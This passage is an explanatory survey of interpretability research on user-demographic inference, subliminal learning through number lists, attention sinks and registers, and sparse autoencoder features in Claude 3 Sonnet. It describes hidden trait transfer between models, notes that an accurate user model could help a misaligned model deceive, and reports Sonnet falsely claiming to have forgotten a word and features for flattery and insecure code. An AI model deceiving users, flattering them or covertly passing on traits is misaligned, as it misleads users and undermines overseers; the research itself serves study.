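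Models seem to infer less about writers from ordinary conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to name users' demographics from their conversations. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender (an F1 score of 58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For education it scored 33.0, well below the 59.7 from always guessing the most common group. Much of the difference from the Reddit results is probably because Staab and colleagues tested attributes for which they had already found a clue, while many conversations contain none.

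Models may rely on stereotypes when a text gives few clues about its writer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which student wrote which. The 17-year-old's answer is formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's is mostly about ice hockey. Random matching would be right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%, and usually attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the older students.

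Formal writing is often a fair clue to age, but it is a shortcut that fails when a teenager is writing for a teacher. Lee chose the three texts because they go against the stereotype, and they are too few to show how often models make this mistake. More surprisingly, the good scores fell when Lee withheld the three ages and asked the models to estimate freely. Fable 5 came close to the teenager's real age in 26% of trials, and the three weakest models never did. A good part of Fable 5's earlier 94% must have come from comparing the answers with one another and with the ages on offer.

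### Representations of the user

All of these tests measure only what a model writes. To find out what it represents, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained "reading probes" on activations taken after prompting the model about the user, and "control probes", which they used to steer the model, on activations from the end of the user's message. The reading probes were 94 to 98% accurate and the control probes 91 to 96%.

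The researchers built these probes into a dashboard that shows users what the chatbot assumes about them and lets them change it. They steered some of the model's layers in the direction given by a control probe's weights for the chosen group. They also found that the model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it assumed to be men than to users it assumed to be women.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations by playing users with assigned attributes such as age and gender, so the text itself tends to reveal those attributes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier, without a language model, on the words, word pairs and letter sequences in the same conversations. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

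| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 | 97 | 95 |

A classifier using only the wording did as well as the reading probes, within the margin of error, and slightly better than the control probes. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. These probe scores can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a representation of its user, though Garg's results don't show that it lacks one. Garg did not test the steering, which is separate evidence.

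In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), researchers estimated the ages of 300 writers from a small sample of the running state that a Qwen model keeps as it processes text. The estimates were off by an average of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age. The same doubt applies to this result, because the writers in the dataset, SynthPAI, are invented people whose comments a language model wrote.

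Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of this problem by controlling the text. They trained probes on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, using only introductions that state the attribute outright ("I am a 16-year-old") or leave it out. They then applied the probes to template conversations in which the user never says who they are but mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with some group.

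After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. A word classifier trained on the same introductions could not connect miso soup with any group, so the connection must come from the language model. The probes are less reliable on text unlike their training text, and those on Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child" in neutral conversations. The comparison with neutral topics mostly corrects for this.

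When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", the story included Korean street food and K-pop. Even when users stated their gender, the probe on Llama indicated the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations if they then talked about interests associated with another gender.

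Steering could correct this when the user had stated an attribute. When the activations were pushed towards the stated group, the model's most likely completion of "I think the gender of this user is" (or the same sentence for another attribute) was that group in more than 77% of conversations. Pushing towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. One possible reason is that "no information" isn't a direction the model uses. The probe had to learn to separate introductions with an attribute from those without one, and the boundary it learned may have little to do with how the model stores assumptions about a user.

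*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a model's assumptions about the user may be wrong, so the user's true attributes may be the wrong labels for training a probe to detect those assumptions. Its method instead learns a compact representation of what the model assumes, optimised for both reading and changing those assumptions. Changing the user's assumed intent altered whether the model refused the same request. This representation describes the person the model is talking to, whereas the persona features that other researchers have extracted describe the character the model itself plays. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that an accurate picture of the user would also help a misaligned model deceive people, because a lie works better when it fits what the listener already believes.

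### A preference passed on through numbers

People can usually see the clues in these examples once somebody points them out. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of trace that people can't see. They found that a language model can acquire another model's favourite animal from lists of numbers the other model wrote, and they called this effect "subliminal learning".

The student is fine-tuned on another model's output rather than trained on raw text. It still learns by predicting the next token, and nobody labels the numbers with an animal, but they all come from a single model that the researchers had given a preference. The result doesn't show that models trained on web pages absorb hidden traits of human writers.

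Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and think about them all the time. The teacher then continued 30,000 lists of random numbers. The researchers filtered out every continuation that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on these continuations, and a control student on continuations the same model had written without any such instruction. They then asked both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal was.

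In Qwen2.5-7B, the student often named the teacher's animal more than the control did, which confirmed the original finding. The effect was larger for politicians than for animals. In the most extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher biased toward him, compared with 0.06% for the control.

Nothing obvious in the numbers explains this. The teacher's lists and the control's both favoured runs such as 123 and 678. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart for one of the animals, the panda. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

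### Why matching numbers can move a preference

In the usual explanation, the same weights produce both the numbers and the favourite animal. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero. Its output on number prompts is $w_1+w_2$, and its liking for owls is $w_1$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $w_1$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student then learns to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although none of its training examples mentioned them.

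More generally, let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point and $\Delta$ is a small change. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the output for some prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training the student to match it, with squared error and step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

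$$\delta=\eta\,J^{T}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change $\Delta$, whatever the prompt is about. If $\Delta$ came from a small training step that strengthened the preference, the student's step will also strengthen it or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

This depends on a shared starting point. If another model's preference for owls depends on a third weight that has no effect on numbers, it can learn the number output perfectly without gaining that preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. It also cites later work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. The gradient argument doesn't predict that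 transfer, which probably happens because broad text gives the teacher more room to express the trait in ways any model could learn.

The argument also fits the main experiment only loosely. A teacher with an instruction in its prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, so $\Delta$ has to stand for a hypothetical weight change with the same effect as the instruction. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, came closer to the conditions of the proof by steering the teacher instead. Adding a fixed direction to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing that layer's bias terms, which are weights. They found that the gradients of the resulting data correlated with the steering direction, as the argument predicts. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama,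 which suggests that the signal lies in arbitrary details of the weights more than in any meaning of the numbers.

### How fragile the effect is

The effect varies with the model, the animal and the training data. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teacher models that favored them. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. Single digits worked better than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect because they leave less room for a hidden signal. Training on the animal teachers' lists also damaged Qwen, whose rate of proper one-word answers fell from 99% to about half.

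Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, limits how complex the change can be, while $\alpha$ sets its size. Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

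The toy model suggests why the effect could weaken when the student has more weights to adjust. If 100 weights, rather than two, contribute equally to the number output, each needs to rise by only 0.01, and the student gets a hundredth of the teacher's liking for owls. The gradient argument guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not its size.

The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Qwen's default instructions begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. When Nief and colleagues tested a student trained with those instructions, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions present, but in only 12.9% without them. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently learned to produce the teacher's numbers through a bias that the word triggered.

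This makes the earlier failures harder to interpret. Van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8 throughout, as Cloud and colleagues had for open models. Nief and colleagues found that rank 8 suits cats, while eagles do best at rank 64, so Ministral might show the effect at another setting. (They found no effect at any rank for dolphins, or in Llama 3.1.)

It is also unclear how many of the original results the objection applies to. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how the service fine-tunes models and no longer offers it for the GPT-4 models in the study, so outside researchers can't check whether those results also depended on LoRA.

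## Attention to first tokens and empty background

Each attention head in a transformer computes a weight for every token it can draw on, and these weights can be inspected. In some image models they form recognisable pictures. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found heads whose weights trace the outlines of objects, in a model trained without labels or outlines. Other patterns are harder to understand. Language models give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, and many large image transformers give much of theirs to patches of empty background.

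### Heads that outline objects

DINO, introduced by Caron and colleagues, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two are given different crops of the same photograph. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The loss is computed from the class token and does not use the locations of objects.

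The researchers looked at how much the class token attended to each patch in the last layer. Different heads picked out different objects or parts of objects, including a small flag and partly hidden bushes. To measure this, they kept the patches that together received 60% of a head's attention and compared them with the true outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The score is the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together.

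DINO's best head scored 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained on labels and 22.0% for one with random weights. Two shapes of equal size that score 45.9% share about 63% of their area. Using the best head inflates the scores of both DINO and the supervised model.

Caron and colleagues suggest that object outlines appear with self-supervised methods in general. This is probably because the main object tends to appear in both crops, which is probably also why SimCLR seems to rely on people holding fish.

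### The first token of a text

A language model stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so a long conversation eventually fills the memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, but the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens were gone.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

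The opening words of a book are probably of little use for predicting a sentence in the middle. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their content.

Attention maps of Llama-2-7B showed heavy weight on the first token in every layer after the first two. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Other models depended on them less. In Pythia-12B, for example, restoring four initial tokens to the attention window lowered perplexity from 21.62 to 12.09, a much smaller change than in Llama. With the sinks kept, several families of models could process 4 million tokens, although they still had no access to anything that dropped out of the window.

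### Background patches that describe the whole picture

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) began with a disappointing result from DINOv2, a model that did very well on other tasks. LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, correctly located only 35.3% of them on one test when it used DINOv2's features, compared with 61.9% when it used features from the earlier DINO.

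DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in the background. The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms (a token's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers appeared around the 15th of 40 layers, and only after a third of training. Of the six model sizes tested, only the three largest had them. Darcet and colleagues also found them in OpenCLIP and in a supervised transformer, but not in the original DINO.

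Most of the outliers were patches that looked very much like their neighbours. To find out what information they contained, the researchers trained linear probes on one token at a time. The table gives the probes' accuracy as a percentage, and the last column is for predicting where in the picture the patch came from.

| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft type | Car model | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
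| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | – |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 41.7 |
| Outlier patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 22.8 |

A single outlier patch, usually from the background, was nearly as good as the class token for identifying an aircraft. But it held less information about its own position than an ordinary patch, and a probe reconstructed its original pixels less accurately. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

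Retraining the models with registers, the spare tokens that also hold whole-image concepts in DINOv2, removed the outliers from the patches. The registers had high norms instead. With DINOv2, LOST's score rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. LOST's score with OpenCLIP fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

### Where a head puts unused weight

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head distribute all its attention weight even when no token is useful.

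Suppose a head can draw on 1,000 tokens with equal scores. Each gets 0.1% of the weight, and the head adds the average of 1,000 mostly irrelevant values to the current token. If the first token's score then rises by 10, its weight becomes

$$\alpha_1=\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999}\approx 0.96$$

When a head gives 96% of its attention to the first of 1,000 tokens, the other 999 share the remaining 4%. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

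This also explains why deleting the first token does so much damage. Without it, the 999 other tokens would share all the weight, and each one's share would be 23 times as large. Heads that had added almost nothing would then add a lot of irrelevant material in every layer.

The first token is a convenient place for unused attention weight because every later token can attend to it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value in Llama-3-8B is much smaller than those of other tokens, so the weight placed on it adds little to the output. Its key is also small but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its attention score is still high.

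They also tested the explanation by training small language models with about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the standard model, 18% of heads were sink heads. When they replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so that the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1, the share fell to 0.4%. When they kept the new function but made the weights add up to 1 again, it rose to 30%.

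Another test gave every head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. With this key, 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key, and none had one at the first token. When the fixed value was large instead of zero, most of those sinks disappeared and sinks returned to the first token. Together these experiments are strong evidence that the sink holds attention weight the head doesn't need, and that it must add little to the head's output.

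### Very large activations that hardly change

The softmax explains why a sink is useful, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an important part of how a model turns an ordinary word into one. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output for a short sentence were enormous. The largest averaged about 2,557, compared with about 0.2 for a typical number. These enormous numbers always occurred at the same two positions in a token's list of numbers, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

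Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's list of numbers to a standard size. If a list of 4,096 numbers included entries of 2,557 and −1,507, rescaling would shrink an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004. The rescaled list then contains almost nothing of the original word, so the token has nearly the same key and value in every text.

When Sun and colleagues set the four large numbers to zero in one layer, Llama's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four ordinary numbers to zero had no such effect. When they instead set the large numbers to their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but they act as bias terms and carry no information about the particular text.

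Sun and colleagues argue that registers in image models do the same job, which challenges the idea that registers store information about the image. In DINOv2 models trained with registers, they replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues showed that outlier patches contain a description of the image, and Sun and colleagues showed that the class token can be used to recognise ImageNet's categories without the description in the registers. These findings are compatible because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, though other tasks might still depend on the description. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that, in models that combine images and text, sinks carry information about the whole scene that affects the generated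 text.

### How training data and settings move the sink

Gu and colleagues also varied how they trained their small models. Sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps, but did not appear when the training data were too limited. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%. Increasing it further made the model worse and removed most of the sinks.

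The position of the attention sink depends on the training data. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that position.

Whether the text is meaningful hardly matters. In the full-sized Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads were sink heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. But when the text was a single repeated token, none were. The first token can attend only to itself, while later ones receive a mixture of values. If all the tokens are the same, that mixture is identical to the first token's value. Llama represents only the relative positions of tokens, so nothing then distinguishes the first token from the rest. GPT-2 XL, which has a learned embedding for each position, still had sinks in 62% of its heads on repeated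 tokens.

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) identified a circuit in two blocks of layers that creates the sink at the first token. They found that the circuit depends only on the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones, not on the meaning of the text, which fits the results with random and repeated text.

### Protection against too much mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, asked why models would need to switch off so many attention heads. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the 16,128 heads gave the start-of-text marker more than 80% of their weight on average. The share of such heads was 73% in the 70B model and 46% in the 8B model.

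"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer adds an average of other tokens' values to each token. Over many layers, this can make the tokens so alike that the model can no longer distinguish them. Longer texts and deeper models make the problem worse, so both should lead to stronger sinks.

Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces had many, though all had similar losses. This is the best evidence for their account, because softmax weights must add up to 1 however short the text is, so that requirement can't be enough to produce a sink.

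Their other evidence is weaker. The increase with model size in Llama could also be because larger models have more specialised heads, which are useful less often. Barbero and colleagues also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and found that this affected other tokens much more without the start marker. But removing the marker may have disrupted the model in other ways. Removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in one of their own small models, which was trained with the marker always in first place.

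These explanations mostly cover different questions. Large activations are part of how a model builds a sink, the softmax makes sinks useful, and over-mixing may explain why models need more of them as they grow. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) goes further and argues that sinks are necessary, using tasks that depend on a trigger. A head in Gemma 7B provides a natural example of such a task. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise.

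### Giving heads another way to switch off

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, a model with a proper one should not need them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that Miller proposed in 2023, which adds a constant to the softmax. With the constant set to 1, the weights become

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. If 1,000 tokens all have a score of −10, their weights add up to only 4%, the same share that the other tokens had in the example with a sink. The remaining 96% goes nowhere.

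Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, but it still relied on several initial tokens. Putting a learned sink token at the start of every training text worked better. With only that token and the most recent 1,023, the model's perplexity was 18.01, about as good as with more initial tokens.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried a more flexible switch. They multiplied the output $o$ of each head by a gate calculated from the current token's list $h$:

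$$o'=o\odot\sigma(W_g h)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows results for language models with 15 billion weights. The second column gives the average share of attention on the first token, and the third gives the average size of the largest activation in each layer.

| Gate | First token's share | Largest activation | Perplexity |
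|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the values instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |
| On the output, but the same for every token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |

The sink almost disappeared when the gate could close and could respond to the current token. When the gate could close no more than halfway, the sink stayed nearly as strong as before. One would expect this if the sink's main function is to switch heads off.

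Attention sinks and very large activations usually occur together, but the gate on the values removed most of the very large activations and left a substantial sink. Qiu and colleagues therefore conclude that a model can have sinks without such activations.

The lower perplexity isn't necessarily due to the weaker sink. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size lowered perplexity to 5.85 even without a gate. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra flexibility from putting a nonlinear step between two linear ones.

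Gates helped most when the researchers extended models beyond the text length used in training. On a test with 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, the scores were 79.8 and 79.5, so the sink did little harm at that length.

Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach and improved language models by making the sink form earlier in training. Their models did about as well as models with gated attention. The sink itself therefore seems to be neither good nor bad for performance. Models probably benefit from having a dependable way to switch off a head, whether through a sink or a gate.

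### Moving the outliers in image models

Registers originally required retraining a model from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to add them to a model that was already trained. In a version of OpenCLIP, the outliers appeared after the sixth MLP layer, where the same few units (fewer than ten) were highly active on every outlier patch.

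These units control where the outliers appear. Jiang and colleagues copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the unit's activation to zero at every other patch. The outlier and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. Changing random units had little effect.

They then added a blank token to the input and moved the outliers there. In DINOv2, this raised a segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as for a model trained with registers. Setting the units to zero without moving the activations lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model depends on the outliers even though they spoil the attention maps.

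Moving an outlier onto a patch also erases much of what the patch contained. Jiang and colleagues used this effect to defend against typographic attacks by moving outliers onto the misleading words, and reported that it improved robustness by 43%.

However, removing the outliers doesn't bring all the attention back to the object. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that registers reduce the high norms, but that the norms are not the root cause of the problem. Image transformers still score many background patches as highly relevant. Removing the top-scoring half of the patches hardly changed a trained model's accuracy on ImageNet.

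The paper attributes this to "lazy aggregation". Most patches in a photograph are background, and attention can carry information about the object to any of them. Training on a label for the whole image doesn't require that information to stay where the object is. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead cites an argument that the softmax causes the outliers by concentrating attention on a few tokens. Both could be true, since a patch could become relevant to the whole image without having an extreme norm.

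### Whether attention weights explain an output

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain what a model does. The argument in favour is that information can pass between tokens in a transformer only through attention, so a token that gets no weight from any head can't affect the others. Barbero and colleagues note this role of attention when they call the weights a natural thing to study. The argument against is that the weights leave out the values, and that later layers may not use what a head passes on.

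Attention sinks are a clear example of why attention weights can mislead when the size of the values is ignored. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, whose value has length 0.05, and 10% to the word "not", whose value has length 2. The first token contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and "not" contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An attention map would highlight the first token, although "not" contributes more than four times as much. The apostrophe head in Gemma has a similar imbalance, with the start marker having the smallest value and the apostrophe the largest among the tokens that Barbero and colleagues plotted.

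Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector would correct for this, but a token's position can also be a poor guide to its content. An outlier patch in the sky may contain little information about the sky and a lot about the aircraft. A model that attends to the patch could therefore be using information about the aircraft, while someone who saw only the attention map might wrongly conclude that it relied on the background. Similarly, a language model that attends to a comma may be retrieving the sentiment of the preceding words.

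A sink can also be essential to a model without explaining a particular answer. Llama fails without its large activations but works normally when they are set to the same values for every text, so they can't explain why it answers one question differently from another. The amount of weight on the sink can still be informative, because a sudden drop may mean that the attention head has found what it detects.

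Sun and colleagues suggest that building the biases into the model could make attention maps easier to interpret. Gates would also remove the bright first column from the map, but a reader would need to see the gates as well as the attention weights. In Qiu and colleagues' best gated model, the average gate value was only 0.116, so a head could attend strongly to a word and then pass on almost nothing.

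Changing attention weights gives better evidence of their influence than looking at them. When Hufe and colleagues forced CLIP's text-reading heads to attend more to the image patches, misleading words became more effective, so those weights did influence the answer. The overlap scores for DINO show that its heads find objects, but not how much the class token's output would change if they attended to something else.

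## Features extracted from large language models

Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activations into a large dictionary of features. Early work applied them to small language models, including one with a single layer, and it was unclear whether they would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released that March. A year later, researchers at OpenAI used the same method to study why training a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it malicious in general. The method has since drawn serious criticism, some of which its users accept.

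### Millions of directions in one layer

The Anthropic team trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Because every earlier layer adds to this stream, a feature that several layers build together should appear there in one piece.

The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

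A common measure of how much a dictionary captures is the explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $\hat h$ is the autoencoder's copy and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0. All three dictionaries scored at least 0.65, so up to 35% of the variation in Sonnet's middle layer is missing from the features.

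The autoencoders' training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and included no images or conversations between a user and an assistant. Many of the features still responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures.

### How the features got their names

To interpret a feature, the team looked at the texts that activated it most, with help from labels written by a language model. They checked four simple features more closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (the feature's label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it fits the text exactly). The labels nearly always fitted the texts that produced strong activations, but fitted less well when activations were weak. The bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on texts about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

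These ratings show whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in each one.

The team had picked the four features because they were easy to interpret, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random units. Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict the activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features were not copies of single units. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in any earlier layer.

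### Bridges, bugs and flattery

When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows the feature can control what Sonnet writes about, though the value was far outside the feature's normal range.

A feature for errors in code is better evidence that the dictionary contains abstract ideas. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on other kinds of error, such as dividing by zero. Setting the feature to three times its maximum made Sonnet produce an error message for a correct program. Setting it to minus five times the maximum made Sonnet give the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

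Other features could make Sonnet behave badly. With a feature for insecure code set to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that set aside one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security hole. It did not make this mistake in its normal version. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally pointed out that the saying is old. With a feature for flattery set to five times its maximum, it called the user "an unmatched genius".

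The researchers searched Sonnet for features such as those for insecure code and flattery, which nobody had set out to build into the model. They found the insecure-code feature by training a classifier on the features' activity in a small set of safe and vulnerable programs. Someone has to name the category before this kind of search can begin, as with Google's search for a face unit in 2012.

A feature for internal conflict came closer to being a discovery. When the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although its architecture doesn't allow it to forget. The feature, which responds to people facing a dilemma, was among those active just before this reply. When the researchers set it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted this feature's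 involvement. Its exact role is uncertain, however, because turning up a feature for honesty also produced a truthful answer.

The researchers found another odd collection of features by asking Sonnet about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?", and leaving out any feature that also fired when they asked about the weather. The most active remaining features included ones for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, ghosts and souls, being trapped, and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Sonnet may have picked up these associations from stories about robots. The researchers warn against reading these features as signs of feelings or bad intentions, since a model might also use a feature for emotions when it tells a user that it has none.

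### Strong activity and real influence

A feature can be very active without affecting the answer. Templeton and colleagues studied this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Sonnet correctly answers Sacramento, and its next most likely capital is Albany. They estimated each feature's influence on this choice as

$$A_i=f_i\;d_i\cdot\nabla_h\big(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

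where $f_i$ is the feature's activity, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\ell$ is the score that Sonnet gives a word before the softmax. If a feature has an activity of 2, and each unit of movement along its direction widens Sacramento's lead by 0.5, its estimated influence is 1. They also switched off each feature in turn to measure the true effect.

The five most influential features were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the steps a person would take to work out the answer. The California feature ranked only 97th by activity. Of the ten features with the largest true effect, eight were also among the ten with the highest estimated effect, but only three were among the ten most active. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked and found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts. Still, the example shows that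 a list of the most active features can be a poor guide to how a model reaches an answer.

### What the dictionaries missed

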